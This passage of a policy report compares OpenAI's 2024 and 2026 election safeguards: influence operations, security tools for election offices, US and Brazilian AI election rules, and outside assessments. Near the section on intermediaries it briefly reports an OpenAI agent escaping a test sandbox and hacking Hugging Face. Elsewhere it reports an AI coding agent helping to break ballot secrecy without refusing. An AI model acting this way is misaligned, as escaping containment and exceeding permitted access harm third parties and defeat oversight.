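Different targets make the two election cycles even harder to compare. STORM-2035 wrote about the US presidential candidates, whereas none of the three 2026 reports used for the table describes an operation focused on the midterms. The rise in ratings is evidence that some operators who use ChatGPT now reach more people, but not that they reached more American voters.

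### OpenAI's claim about the 2024 election

On 8 November 2024, three days after the US vote, OpenAI said it had not seen evidence of election-related influence operations "attracting viral engagement or building sustained audiences" through its models. The published cases are consistent with this. STORM-2035, the clearest example of an operation that used ChatGPT to write about the candidates, reached almost nobody. The follow-up bans reported in February 2025 involved only a few tweets and articles.

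However, the claim covers only operations that OpenAI had found, and only what they achieved with OpenAI's models, not with another company's product or an open-weight model. OpenAI could see how many people liked a public post it had traced, but not how many received the same text in a private message. Three days was also very little time. Dark Clark's internal reports show that investigators may not learn who ran a campaign until long afterwards.

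Another problem with using engagement as the test is that it would have missed Bogus Bylines, whose articles often attracted few comments or shares. OpenAI still rated the operation a four. An article in a real publication can matter without going viral, since other writers may cite it and search engines and chatbots may find it.

According to Jackson and Hendrix, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. The Clemson researchers traced invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches, which a count of likes would miss. But a change in searches doesn't show a change in votes. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

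So OpenAI's statement was probably true, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted operations had no audience in 2024. Much of an operation can happen outside the company's view, as a case from October 2026 shows. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI probably generated the video and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its false claims.

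OpenAI had closed its Sora app months earlier, so the video most likely came from another company's tool. In that case, OpenAI would have had no account to ban and could only have tried to keep ChatGPT from repeating the story.

### The Election Operations Center

OpenAI's "war room" for the midterms brought existing teams together to handle problems quickly. Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would respond to emerging issues and enforce OpenAI's policies as people went to vote, and would help users get reliable information about how to vote. WPXI described its work as identifying the spread of misinformation and other possible disruption. Parks reported that it was also tasked with preventing OpenAI's own models from acting in a "rogue way". OpenAI doesn't seem to have disclosed how many people worked there.

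OpenAI and Anthropic each set up an election war room for the first time, according to 陈 (2026) in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, an article for the Chinese news site The Paper. The idea was less new to the technology industry. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called it "an old playbook" and asked whether it was working.

The centre's main advantage was probably speed. OpenAI's investigations can take months, and a false story about polling hours does its damage in a day. If users reported that ChatGPT was giving the wrong closing time in one county, a team with engineers and policy staff on call could correct the answer while the polls were still open. The team could also close an account mass-producing the false story, provided it was on OpenAI's service.

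OpenAI appears to have published no results from the centre in the month after the vote, so whether any of this happened is unknown. In 2024 it released its first figures within three days of the vote. Readers could have answered Newton's question if OpenAI had published even a short account of how many election-related reports the centre received, how many accounts it closed and how long each decision took.

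## Security tools for election offices and voting-machine makers

People can also disrupt an election through cyberattacks, such as breaking into a voter registration database or knocking a results website offline. OpenAI's 2024 plan did not address such attacks. In 2026, OpenAI offered security tools to voting-equipment makers, and later to state election offices.

### Why OpenAI added security to its plan

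Between the two plans, AI models became much better at finding flaws in software. OPB's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) gives the example of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. In the first three months of 2026, its developers found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the previous two years. An AI tool also flagged more than 100 bugs in code that people and conventional analysis programs had already checked.

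AI that can find software flaws also helps attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking skills. It gave early access to roughly fifty organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix software flaws first. *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* (Whelan, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited no election authorities or election technology companies. Moira Whelan, who works on election technology for the organisation CaraDem, thinks Anthropic left them out because elections bring AI companies little revenue.

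*Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, in the newsletter electionscience, urged readers to persuade Anthropic to include election technology. Then, on 27 May, OpenAI made its offer to voting-machine makers, companies that Anthropic had left out. OpenAI did not present the offer as a reply to such requests.

Specialists differ on how much AI changes the danger. Whelan considers cyberattacks on elections a matter of "when, not if". But in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center describes the new threat as different "only in degree — not in kind" from what officials had prepared for. He notes that nearly every vote now has a paper record, while a quarter of votes in 2016 did not. Paper records protect the count very well but do less for the rest of the process. If an attack disables the electronic voter lists at polling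 places, paper copies let people vote, though probably after a longer wait.

A case from Georgia fits Tisler's description. In Princeton CITP's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, a researcher describes pointing an AI coding agent to a published paper about a flaw in ballot scanners. The agent never refused, and within a couple of hours the researcher had a way to analyse ballots from the May 2026 primary that threatened their secrecy, without touching a voting machine. The flaw had been public for almost four years, but AI made it much easier to exploit.

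### The loss of federal help

During the 2024 election, local offices could get free vulnerability scans and security assessments from the federal government, much of it from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA also funded EI-ISAC, a centre that warned election officials about threats in other states.

On 3 March 2025, CISA confirmed to state officials that it had halted its election security work and stopped funding the centre, according to Votebeat (2025). Newsday put the cut at about $10 million a year, including money for a second cybersecurity programme. The centre continued with paying members. In April 2026, Congress directed the government to restore the centre's funding, but by September none of the more than $39.6 million had arrived, according to a letter by two senior Democrats published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026).

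Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told the news site NOTUS that his state received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026 (*States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*). Minnesota hired private firms to run the security tests and exercises that the government used to provide. Its secretary of state, Steve Simon, said intelligence briefings were harder to replace, because "that is not something that we can just go to a store and buy".

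Some officials were not worried. Missouri's Denny Hoskins told NOTUS he trusted the Trump administration to help with any attacks, and Raffensperger said Georgia was ready. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, said CISA was focusing on its legal mission and still shared threat intelligence.

OpenAI's tools could replace some of the lost technical help, such as checks for weak software, though they are a poor substitute for intelligence briefings. OpenAI can explain what AI-assisted hackers are able to do, but it has no obvious way of knowing that they are probing a neighbouring state's voter database unless they use its products.

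### Codex Security

OpenAI's offer came through Daybreak, its programme for defending software, which it had announced shortly before the 2026 plan. Daybreak includes Codex Security, an AI agent that looks for flaws in a developer's code. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes four steps:

1. The agent reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of what the system does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. The developers can correct this description.
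2. It searches for vulnerabilities and ranks them by the damage they could do in that particular system.
3. Where possible, it tries to reproduce each flaw in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to weed out false alarms.
4. It proposes a repair, which a person reviews before adding it to the software.

Suppose a manufacturer scans a program that reads vote totals from memory cards. The threat model should list the cards as a possible way in, since someone could tamper with one. If the agent suspects that a damaged file would crash the program, it can test this by creating such a file in the sandbox. It would then suggest a few lines of code that reject the file.

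In 30 days of testing with outside customers, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits, or saved changes to code. It reported 792 critical flaws, about one for every 1,500 commits, and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI also said that false positives had fallen by more than half during the trial, but it did not publish the rate, so a manufacturer couldn't tell from the announcement how many false alarms to expect.

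The agent is most useful to whoever owns the code. A county that buys its ballot scanners usually can't inspect or change their software, so it depends on the manufacturer to run the agent on it. A state that wrote its own voter registration system could use the agent directly.

Manufacturers already had to let experts try to break into their products. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that certifies voting systems, has required such tests for every system submitted since late 2022, according to its *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026). A recent law now requires them too. Codex Security would therefore probably add most to older systems submitted before late 2022.

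### Trusted Access for Cyber

The second tool in the May offer, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives approved users fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for it with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send before making repairs but a hacker could also send with stolen code. Since refusing everyone would hinder the programmer and helping everyone would assist the hacker, OpenAI chose to check who is asking.

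OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* describes the rules as of May 2026. Vetted security staff could use GPT-5.5 to find vulnerabilities, analyse malware and confirm that a repair worked. OpenAI still blocked its use for stealing passwords, spreading malware and attacking other people's systems. From June, individuals with the most permissive access also had to protect their accounts against phishing, since a hacker who took over an approved account would gain the same access.

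OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working attack, but the version for approved users wrote one for testing a repair. That version still declined to try the attack on a live website. A third model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, tried the attack on one in a controlled demonstration. OpenAI limited access to that model to a small group of defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not specify in its election plan which level voting-machine makers would get.

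### Who was eligible

OpenAI widened its offer between May and October, partly through programmes for governments in general.

| Announced | Who could get access | What OpenAI offered | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2026 | Registered voting-system manufacturers | Codex Security and Trusted Access for Cyber | Not stated |
| 3 September 2026 | Providers of essential services, including state and local governments | Daybreak tools, training and technical help | Subsidised, from a $1 billion fund |
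| 10 September 2026 | Every verified government body in the US | Daybreak Blue, for common defensive work | Half price |
| 20 October 2026 | Registered manufacturers and state election authorities | Special access to cyber-defence models | Free |

In May, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had made the tools available to election officials. But OpenAI's own post offered the tools only to manufacturers registered with the Election Assistance Commission, and promised election officials briefings. The offer left out state voter registration databases, which Russian hackers targeted in 2016.

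The October offer closed much of that gap by including the states. OpenAI also said it was working with "elections services vendors" but did not name any. The term could cover companies that supply voter lists or results websites.

The free offer still did not cover counties and towns, which do most of the work of running American elections. A small county with one part-time technician arguably needed free help more than a state did. Counties and towns could apply for the subsidised programme in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), competing with water utilities and community banks, among others. From 1 October, they could also pay half price under the agreement in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

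Timing also limited how much the tools could help. OpenAI announced free access for states two weeks before election day, when early voting had already begun in some places. A state could still have used the tools to check a website or investigate a suspicious login. But installing new voting software so late would have been risky, and changes to certified systems generally need testing and approval first. Even the manufacturers had only about five months to find a flaw, repair it, get the repair approved and deliver it to counties.

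OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model for this work, on 5 November, two days after the midterms (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). The half-price agreement runs until the end of 2028, so the model and the agreement may matter more for the next presidential election.

### A new role for the secretaries of state

OpenAI partnered with the National Association of Secretaries of State on voting information in 2024. In the 2026 plan, the association appears only as an audience for security briefings, along with the National Association of State Election Directors.

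The change makes some sense because Democracy Works now supplies the voting information, and the association's members decide how to protect many state election systems. OpenAI did not say that the earlier arrangement had ended, and ChatGPT may still link to CanIVote.org.

OpenAI said the briefings covered "the latest cyber capabilities and our tools for defenders", so they were meant to show state officials what current AI models can do to their systems and which OpenAI products might help. Such briefings are useful, particularly for officials who had lost their federal ones, but they also introduce OpenAI's products to possible customers. A state that starts with free access may later pay for it. OpenAI published no agenda or dates, so it is unclear how the time was divided between threats and products.

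### Whether anyone used the tools

OpenAI appears to have published no evidence that any state or manufacturer accepted the offer. In October it wrote that it had "offered" access, but it did not name a recipient, give the number of acceptances or describe a repaired flaw. In September it reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces across Daybreak, but its examples were cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

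Election offices or manufacturers may have used the tools without any public report of it. A manufacturer has good reason to keep a flaw secret until every county has installed the repair, and it may not want to publicize the flaw afterwards. But OpenAI could have said how many states had signed up without revealing anything useful to attackers. It was more open about water systems. After attacks on some of them, OpenAI reported that utility and state teams had used its support to review code, develop repairs and confirm that the repairs worked.

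The closest public example from elections is a bug that security specialists found with the help of AI. It was in logistics software that an independent agency for election information relies on. McLaughlin (2026) reported this on 29 October in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure*. The example shows that people were doing this kind of work before the midterms, but it is not evidence that anyone took up OpenAI's offer.

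The best available results come from open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 858 possible flaws in 41 projects, 263 repairs, and 143 repairs that maintainers accepted, or one accepted repair for every six possible flaws. Some of the others may have been false alarms or still awaiting review, but the figures suggest that fixing flaws takes longer than finding them.

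This is a particular problem for election offices. Whelan writes that most election authorities around the world have little or no cybersecurity budget or staff of their own. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local US officials said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts. Such an office could receive a list of 50 possible flaws from an AI tool and have nobody who can judge which are real.

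OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in September, saying that access is useful only with training and support. It announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares threat information among state and local governments, to help an initial group check what the tools find and organise repairs. The pilot was for public bodies and water systems, and OpenAI did not mention election offices. MS-ISAC had lost federal funding, and officials in at least four states told NOTUS they now paid its fees.

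Whelan proposes a neutral intermediary, probably run by civil society groups, that election authorities would trust with sensitive information and AI companies would work with between elections. This would suit small offices better than a direct offer from OpenAI, because the same specialists could help many of them. It would also give officials independent advice about whether to give an AI agent access to their systems. Officials would have reason to be cautious, since in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

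In some places the main obstacle is money, and a free tool for finding flaws is little help. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades* (2026) reports that officials had long known about the weaknesses in Georgia's voting system, but the state funded neither a $66 million upgrade nor a $15 million software patch. The newspaper found no evidence of tampering. State officials say they have taken other steps to limit the harm, though critics quoted in Fortune's *AI could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment* (2026) want more.

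Finding other weaknesses doesn't require advanced AI. Researchers who examined voting systems used in Puerto Rico's 2024 elections reported at least a dozen serious software vulnerabilities, some of which already had patches. They also found weak passwords and disabled firewalls, but no sign that anyone had exploited these weaknesses, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues*. Tisler advises election offices to start with basics such as installing updates, using a password manager and training staff to spot phishing. Those steps would probably help a county with few technical staff more than access to OpenAI's most capable model would.

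## Election AI laws in the United States and Brazil

When OpenAI wrote its 2024 plan, Congress had passed no law on AI in elections, and no other federal law required the plan's safeguards. OpenAI could have let DALL·E draw politicians or removed the link to CanIVote.org without permission. Most of the 2026 safeguards for American voters were also voluntary. The main exception was marking AI-made images, which California began to require in August 2026. Brazil went much further, and its electoral court made OpenAI explain its safeguards in writing before the October election.

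### The two bills OpenAI supports in Congress

In May 2024, OpenAI endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. A bipartisan group of senators had introduced the bill in September 2023, according to *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). It did not pass, and its sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025 as S. 1213, the version OpenAI supports in its 2026 plan.

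The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The ban would cover fakes that look or sound authentic and would lead a reasonable person to believe, for example, that the candidate had said something they never said. Satire and parody would be exempt. News organisations could show a fake if they told their audience that it was inaccurate or that there were doubts about it.

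If a super PAC used ChatGPT to make a realistic picture of a Senate candidate passed out at a party, then posted it as a news photo, the candidate could sue the super PAC under the bill for damages or ask a court to stop it from spreading the picture. Courts would have to give priority to requests to stop the spread, which matters when the vote is two weeks away. But the candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill would apply to the distributor, so the candidate couldn't sue OpenAI just because its tool had made the picture.

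That makes the bill easy for OpenAI to support. Targeting distributors still makes sense because they decide how a picture is presented. But many distributors are anonymous or abroad, and a candidate would get little from suing the Russian or Iranian operators whose accounts OpenAI closed in 2026.

The bill would also do little about fake voting scenes. It protects candidates for federal office, and only they could sue under it, so it probably wouldn't cover a realistic fake picture of an unnamed election worker throwing away ballots, or a fake of someone running for governor.

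The second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025), or S. 2346, would require the Election Assistance Commission to publish voluntary guidelines for election offices within 60 days. The guidelines would cover the benefits and risks of AI, including cyberattacks and disinformation. The bill would not restrict deepfakes or give AI companies new duties. OpenAI argued that the guidelines are especially important now that AI models have become so capable in cybersecurity.

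S. 2346 would also require a study of how AI affected the 2024 elections, due by 31 July 2026. The bill was apparently still in committee when that date passed. The U.S. Senate Rules Committee had approved an earlier version, *S. 3897* (2024), and sent it to the full Senate.

Both current bills were still with that committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) and PolicySoup's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025). Neither appears to have become law before the midterms. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

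### What California requires of image generators

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state, so it covers OpenAI. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), delayed it until August.

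Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) lists three duties that have applied to AI-made images, video and audio since 2 August:

- The company must put a hidden mark in the content.
- It must give users the option of adding a visible label.
- It must offer the public a free tool for detecting AI-made content.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires the visible label to be clear to a reasonable person and, as far as technically feasible, extremely hard to remove. Text is exempt (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*).

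The measures OpenAI announced in May, about ten weeks before the law took effect, closely match two of these duties. C2PA data and the SynthID watermark are hidden marks, and the public checker is a detection tool. OpenAI added audio support to the checker only days before the law took effect.

OpenAI did not mention the California law in its 2026 plan and presented the measures as its own investment against misleading deepfakes. That is partly fair, because it was already using C2PA data before California passed the act, and one hidden mark would probably have been enough to comply. But by election day OpenAI could no longer have dropped the marks or the checker, even if they had become expensive or unpopular.

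OpenAI's May announcement did not include the visible label. The company may have added the option since, but its August filing in Brazil describes only hidden marks for images.

The act isn't an election law and doesn't ban any images. Someone could make a realistic fake of a candidate, decline the visible label and post it, and OpenAI would have complied as long as the file carried a hidden mark. Several of the requirements may soon change, since TechInformed reports that lawmakers are considering rewriting them.

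### Brazil's rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and writes detailed rules for them. It had already regulated AI for the 2024 local elections. Slides from Mato Grosso's state electoral court (TRE-MT) describe a ban on deepfakes, mandatory notices on AI-made campaign material, limits on chatbots, and liability for technology platforms. OpenAI did not mention these rules in its 2024 plan.

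The TSE went further on 2 March 2026, when its judges unanimously approved a ban on certain AI content around the vote, as Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. Nobody may post or repost new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The ban applies even to properly labelled content, according to the text of the rule published by the TSE. For example, a candidate may not post a new, clearly labelled AI video of themselves on the day before the election.

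ARTIGO 19 (2026), a free-expression group, lists other additions, including rules for AI as a source of election information, an explicit ban on deepfake nudes, and a requirement that companies file compliance plans.

In an order of 27 July, the TSE (2026) set out what these plans had to contain. The order covered services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, including those that let users generate AI content. Companies had to file by 16 August, 17 days after the order was published. Their plans had to list specific measures with deadlines and expected results, because the court would not accept generic commitments or a company's own word as proof of compliance. The TSE could also demand corrections or order a technical audit.

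The consequences for a company that failed to file included a public listing on the court's website and direct demands for the missing information. The court would also bar the company from registering to carry paid election content, which would not have affected OpenAI because it doesn't sell political ads.

### What OpenAI committed to

OpenAI filed its compliance plan on the last day allowed. The public version, OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), is 75 pages long and mostly covers ChatGPT. OpenAI largely excluded businesses and developers who build on its models, arguing that they are responsible for their own products.

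On voting advice, Brazil's requirements are stricter than OpenAI's global plan. Companies must have technical safeguards that keep their chatbots from favouring a candidate or party or recommending a vote. OpenAI responded with measures it already had, such as its neutrality principles, trained refusals, automatic filters and human review. It wrote that these should ensure appropriate handling of requests to rank candidates or recommend a vote, which is weaker than promising that ChatGPT won't recommend anyone.

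OpenAI cited its 2025 bias test as evidence of neutrality, but the test was built around American politics and doesn't show how ChatGPT compares Brazilian presidential candidates in Portuguese.

OpenAI also added a condition for Brazil to its list of permitted campaign work. Campaigns there may use ChatGPT for tasks such as briefings and speeches only if the work doesn't favour or disfavour a candidate. Read literally, this rules out most speeches, since a candidate's speech normally favours the candidate. OpenAI probably meant to exclude only what Brazilian law forbids, but campaigns would have good reason to ask OpenAI to confirm this.

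On deepfakes, OpenAI cited the filters in ChatGPT Images 2.0 and told the court that ChatGPT refuses requests involving unauthorised likenesses. That is hard to reconcile with the October test in which NewsGuard usually got misleading pictures about American candidates. The public version doesn't show whether the filters worked better for Brazilian politicians. OpenAI also listed controls against sexual images made without consent but withheld the details.

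OpenAI agreed to carry out removal orders from the electoral courts by the deadline the court sets, within the technical limits of its service. This covers material that OpenAI hosts or controls, such as shared conversations, public GPTs and websites that users build with ChatGPT. OpenAI can't remove a picture that someone has posted on Instagram. Parties and candidates can report content through OpenAI's web form, but reports from candidates whose identity OpenAI can't verify go into the same queue as everyone else's.

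The court asked about the format and visibility of labels, and OpenAI replied that machine-readable marks were its main method. Voters scrolling past a picture wouldn't see these marks. OpenAI relied on C2PA data, SynthID and the public checker, and acknowledged that ChatGPT's text carried no such mark.

OpenAI must update the plan within 48 hours of a substantial change in risk or features, report extraordinary risks within three days of finding them, and file a consolidated report by 19 December.

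| Subject | Binding duty in Brazil | OpenAI's promise in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voting advice | Safeguards against favouring candidates or recommending a vote | ChatGPT objective by default |
| Fakes of candidates | Safeguards against non-consensual sexual images; no new AI content of candidates around the vote | Ban on using its tools for election interference or deception |
| Removal | Compliance with electoral court orders by the court's deadline | Action against accounts that break its rules |
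| Labelling | A description of how it identifies and labels AI content | Hidden marks and a public checker, both now also duties in California |
| Reporting | Plan, updates and final report, all with deadlines | Regular threat reports, without deadlines |
| Outside checks | Corrections and audits on the court's order | None |

### The duties OpenAI said did not apply

The TSE let companies set aside duties that didn't fit their services if they gave specific reasons. OpenAI did this for six articles of the order, which cover proactive removal of false content, coordinated fake accounts, the restrictions around voting day, paid political ads, the use of personal data for election propaganda, and recommendation systems.

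OpenAI's main argument was that ChatGPT is a private conversation, not a social network. This is convincing for recommendation systems, since ChatGPT has no public feed of political posts, but less convincing for the restrictions around voting day. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Sites in Brazil, which lets users publish their own websites, so someone could use it to post a new AI picture of a candidate the night before the vote. OpenAI compared its role to that of a web host and placed responsibility on the user. It did not offer the court an automatic block for the restricted days.

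The article on coordinated accounts would have required a procedure for telling the court about covert influence operations. OpenAI investigates these operations and publishes reports on them, but in Brazil it did not accept a specific legal duty to tell the court about them. Its three-day deadline for extraordinary risks might still cover a serious case.

### What the Brazilian plan discloses and withholds

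Readers can learn several things from the Brazilian filing that OpenAI left out of its global plan. The most useful is a list of warning signs that its staff watch for during the 2026 elections:

- unusual changes in election-related activity on its products
- attempts to forge official election documents or evidence of fraud
- more attempts to impersonate candidates or election officials
- odd patterns in questions about how to vote
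- new malicious apps connected with elections
- warnings from election authorities, researchers and civil society groups

OpenAI also wrote that it looks for patterns across several interactions, such as someone collecting voter data or repeatedly trying to impersonate a candidate. In the global plan it said only that its teams detect "misuse patterns".

OpenAI did not mention image stylization in the August filing and announced that safeguard only after the first round of Brazil's election.

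In the public version's summary of AI measures, OpenAI blacked out the monitoring and evidence for every measure and hid two measures completely. It also withheld the method, frequency and results of its assessment of election risks. The public version seems to fall short of the TSE's order, which did not allow companies to hide an entire measure and required a public figure showing how far each one had achieved its goal. Apart from the old bias results, the public version has almost no such figures. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of the filters would help people get around them. The court received the full text and may have been satisfied with it.

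The consolidated report due on 19 December should fill some of these gaps. OpenAI must give the court the figures it collected during the election, but it can leave its safeguard test results out of the report. OpenAI appears to have published no comparable figures for the US midterms, and no American law requires it to.

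## How observers judged the two plans

Because American law required little of OpenAI, journalists, researchers and campaign groups did most of the checking. Few judged either plan as a whole. Most of the praise came on the day a plan was announced, before anyone could try the new safeguards, while critics usually tested one part at a time.

### First reactions in 2024

Journalists largely described the January 2024 plan without judging it. The Washington Post put the campaigning ban in its headline, with the words "for now", and mentioned that politicians and activists worried about AI misinformation. A month later, OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) listed OpenAI's rules alongside those of Meta, TikTok and Google. Mozilla published the sharpest early criticism, but McCrosky, who wrote it, had tested only whether ChatGPT would write targeted campaign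 ads.

### The 2024 accord and its eight pledges

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. They pledged to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect and respond to deceptive AI content, share what they learned with one another, publish their policies, work with civil society and educate the public.

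The accord had no penalties, and the Brennan Center (2024) called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave the companies some credit but had expected stronger language, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers still saw too little concrete action.

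That May, Senator Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask the signatories what they had done. In September, the accord's organisers invited progress reports, which they published in AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. The Brennan Center sent its own questions in December, when the accord had 27 signatories.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is based on the replies to these three requests. About 85% of the companies had replied to Warner, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the companies that replied covered about two-thirds of the pledges. OpenAI was one of six companies that responded to all three requests, and it reported progress on several pledges.

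That is a good result for openness, but it is little evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted the companies' written claims as true without checking them independently, as its appendix explains. It also found that many replies lacked the detail an outsider would need to verify them. For any future accord, it proposed that companies pay into a common fund for audits, with academics and civil society groups supervising the auditors.

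### Why AI did not decide the 2024 election

Reviewers broadly agreed that AI fakes were less widespread than feared. Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* that it would be "a stretch" to say AI had transformed the US elections, but they warned that some uses might come to light only months or years later.

The reviewers disagreed more about the reasons. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, quotes Paul Barrett of New York University, who thought people hadn't needed generative AI to mislead voters. Much of the viral misinformation was text posts, real footage taken out of context, and crude edits made without AI. Foreign operations often hired actors for staged videos. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helped build a database of political deepfakes, found that satire was their most common purpose.

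Schiff also partly credited safeguards, including detection tools, public-awareness efforts and outright bans. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) likewise credited AI companies and public policy. Tuquero cited OpenAI's refusals to depict politicians as one example, but noted that ChatGPT still wrote campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters.

Barrett's explanation seems stronger, at least for OpenAI. People whom ChatGPT refused could have made the same pictures with a laxer tool such as Midjourney, so if many had badly wanted such fakes, OpenAI's filter would mostly have driven them to such tools. Legal penalties may also have discouraged some people. The consultant behind a fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, which cost a dollar to make, faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

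### Praise for the 2026 plan

David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, welcomed the 2026 plan the day it came out. He told CyberScoop that technology companies have an obligation to give users accurate information, that OpenAI appeared to be meeting it, and that he hoped others would follow. Becker is an experienced judge of election policy, but he was responding to an announcement, months before the voting information and live counts he had most reason to welcome would be available.

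CyberScoop was less enthusiastic, noting that parts of the plan came from earlier announcements. OpenAI had already announced the watermark, the bias test, the ban on political ads and the security programme. The main new elements were the two data partnerships and the offer to voting-machine makers. Old safeguards can still protect voters, but the long list makes it look as if OpenAI did more specifically for the 2026 elections than it did.

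Katie Harbath gave the most detailed favourable assessment in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, published in her newsletter, Anchor Change. She found the plan notable because OpenAI was treating election information as a distinct, high-risk category that needs live, authoritative sources as well as what a model learned in training. She called the data partnerships the right kind of decision. Harbath disclosed that she sits on the board of Democracy Works, so she was partly praising her own organisation's arrangement with OpenAI.

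Harbath also noted that the plan's partnerships mainly help with procedural questions, while questions about candidates are harder. As a warning, she cited the 2026 Scottish election, where the think tank Demos found misinformation in 34% of AI services' answers about three constituencies. Some answers gave the wrong election date or invented scandals. Harbath suspected that AI companies had not given Scotland high enough priority, and expected them to prepare for the US midterms first. The 2026 plan fits that expectation, since OpenAI offered little new for countries other than the United States and Brazil.

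OpenAI doesn't mention Warner's March 2026 letter to technology companies in the plan.

### The response from campaigns

Campaign professionals said little about the plan in public. *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026), in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, interpreted the plan as an acknowledgment that voters and consultants were turning to AI, but quoted no consultants. Wilson's complaint that the campaigning rules are arbitrary is the clearest criticism from a campaign professional.

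Voters seem to make a distinction similar to OpenAI's, which lets campaigns use AI for much of their voter data analysis but not for personalised messages to voters. In a May 2026 poll by Harbath and the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, 43% found the analysis at least somewhat acceptable, but only 26% accepted the messages. Wilson may still be right that the line is awkward for campaigns.

Some campaigns were moving toward using chatbots to talk with voters, which OpenAI bans. Two days after the midterms, Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots could give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. This is a better reason for the ban than the fear of persuasion alone, because a chatbot can invent a promise even if it persuades nobody.

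### Criticism from civil society

Civil society groups based their criticism on tests, so it is better supported than most of the praise. But they usually examined several companies together, and none of the main studies assessed OpenAI's plan rule by rule. Norden and Harris found the safeguards of six models easy to bypass and called on the companies, lawmakers and civil society groups to act before November.

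Ahmed called it "encouraging" that OpenAI had caught the Iranian operation that used invented journalists, but said "significant flaws" remained in AI safeguards generally. The Brennan Center's image tests support both points, since ChatGPT improved in October while most competitors did not.

The Brennan Center also wants much stronger laws than the two bills OpenAI endorsed. Panditharatne and colleagues recommended making it easier to sue AI developers that fail to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to voters. They also proposed a ban, in the 60 days before an election, on knowingly spreading deepfakes likely to suppress votes, such as a fake picture of an inaccessible polling place. The deepfake bill OpenAI endorsed would do neither.

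### Rules without enforcement figures

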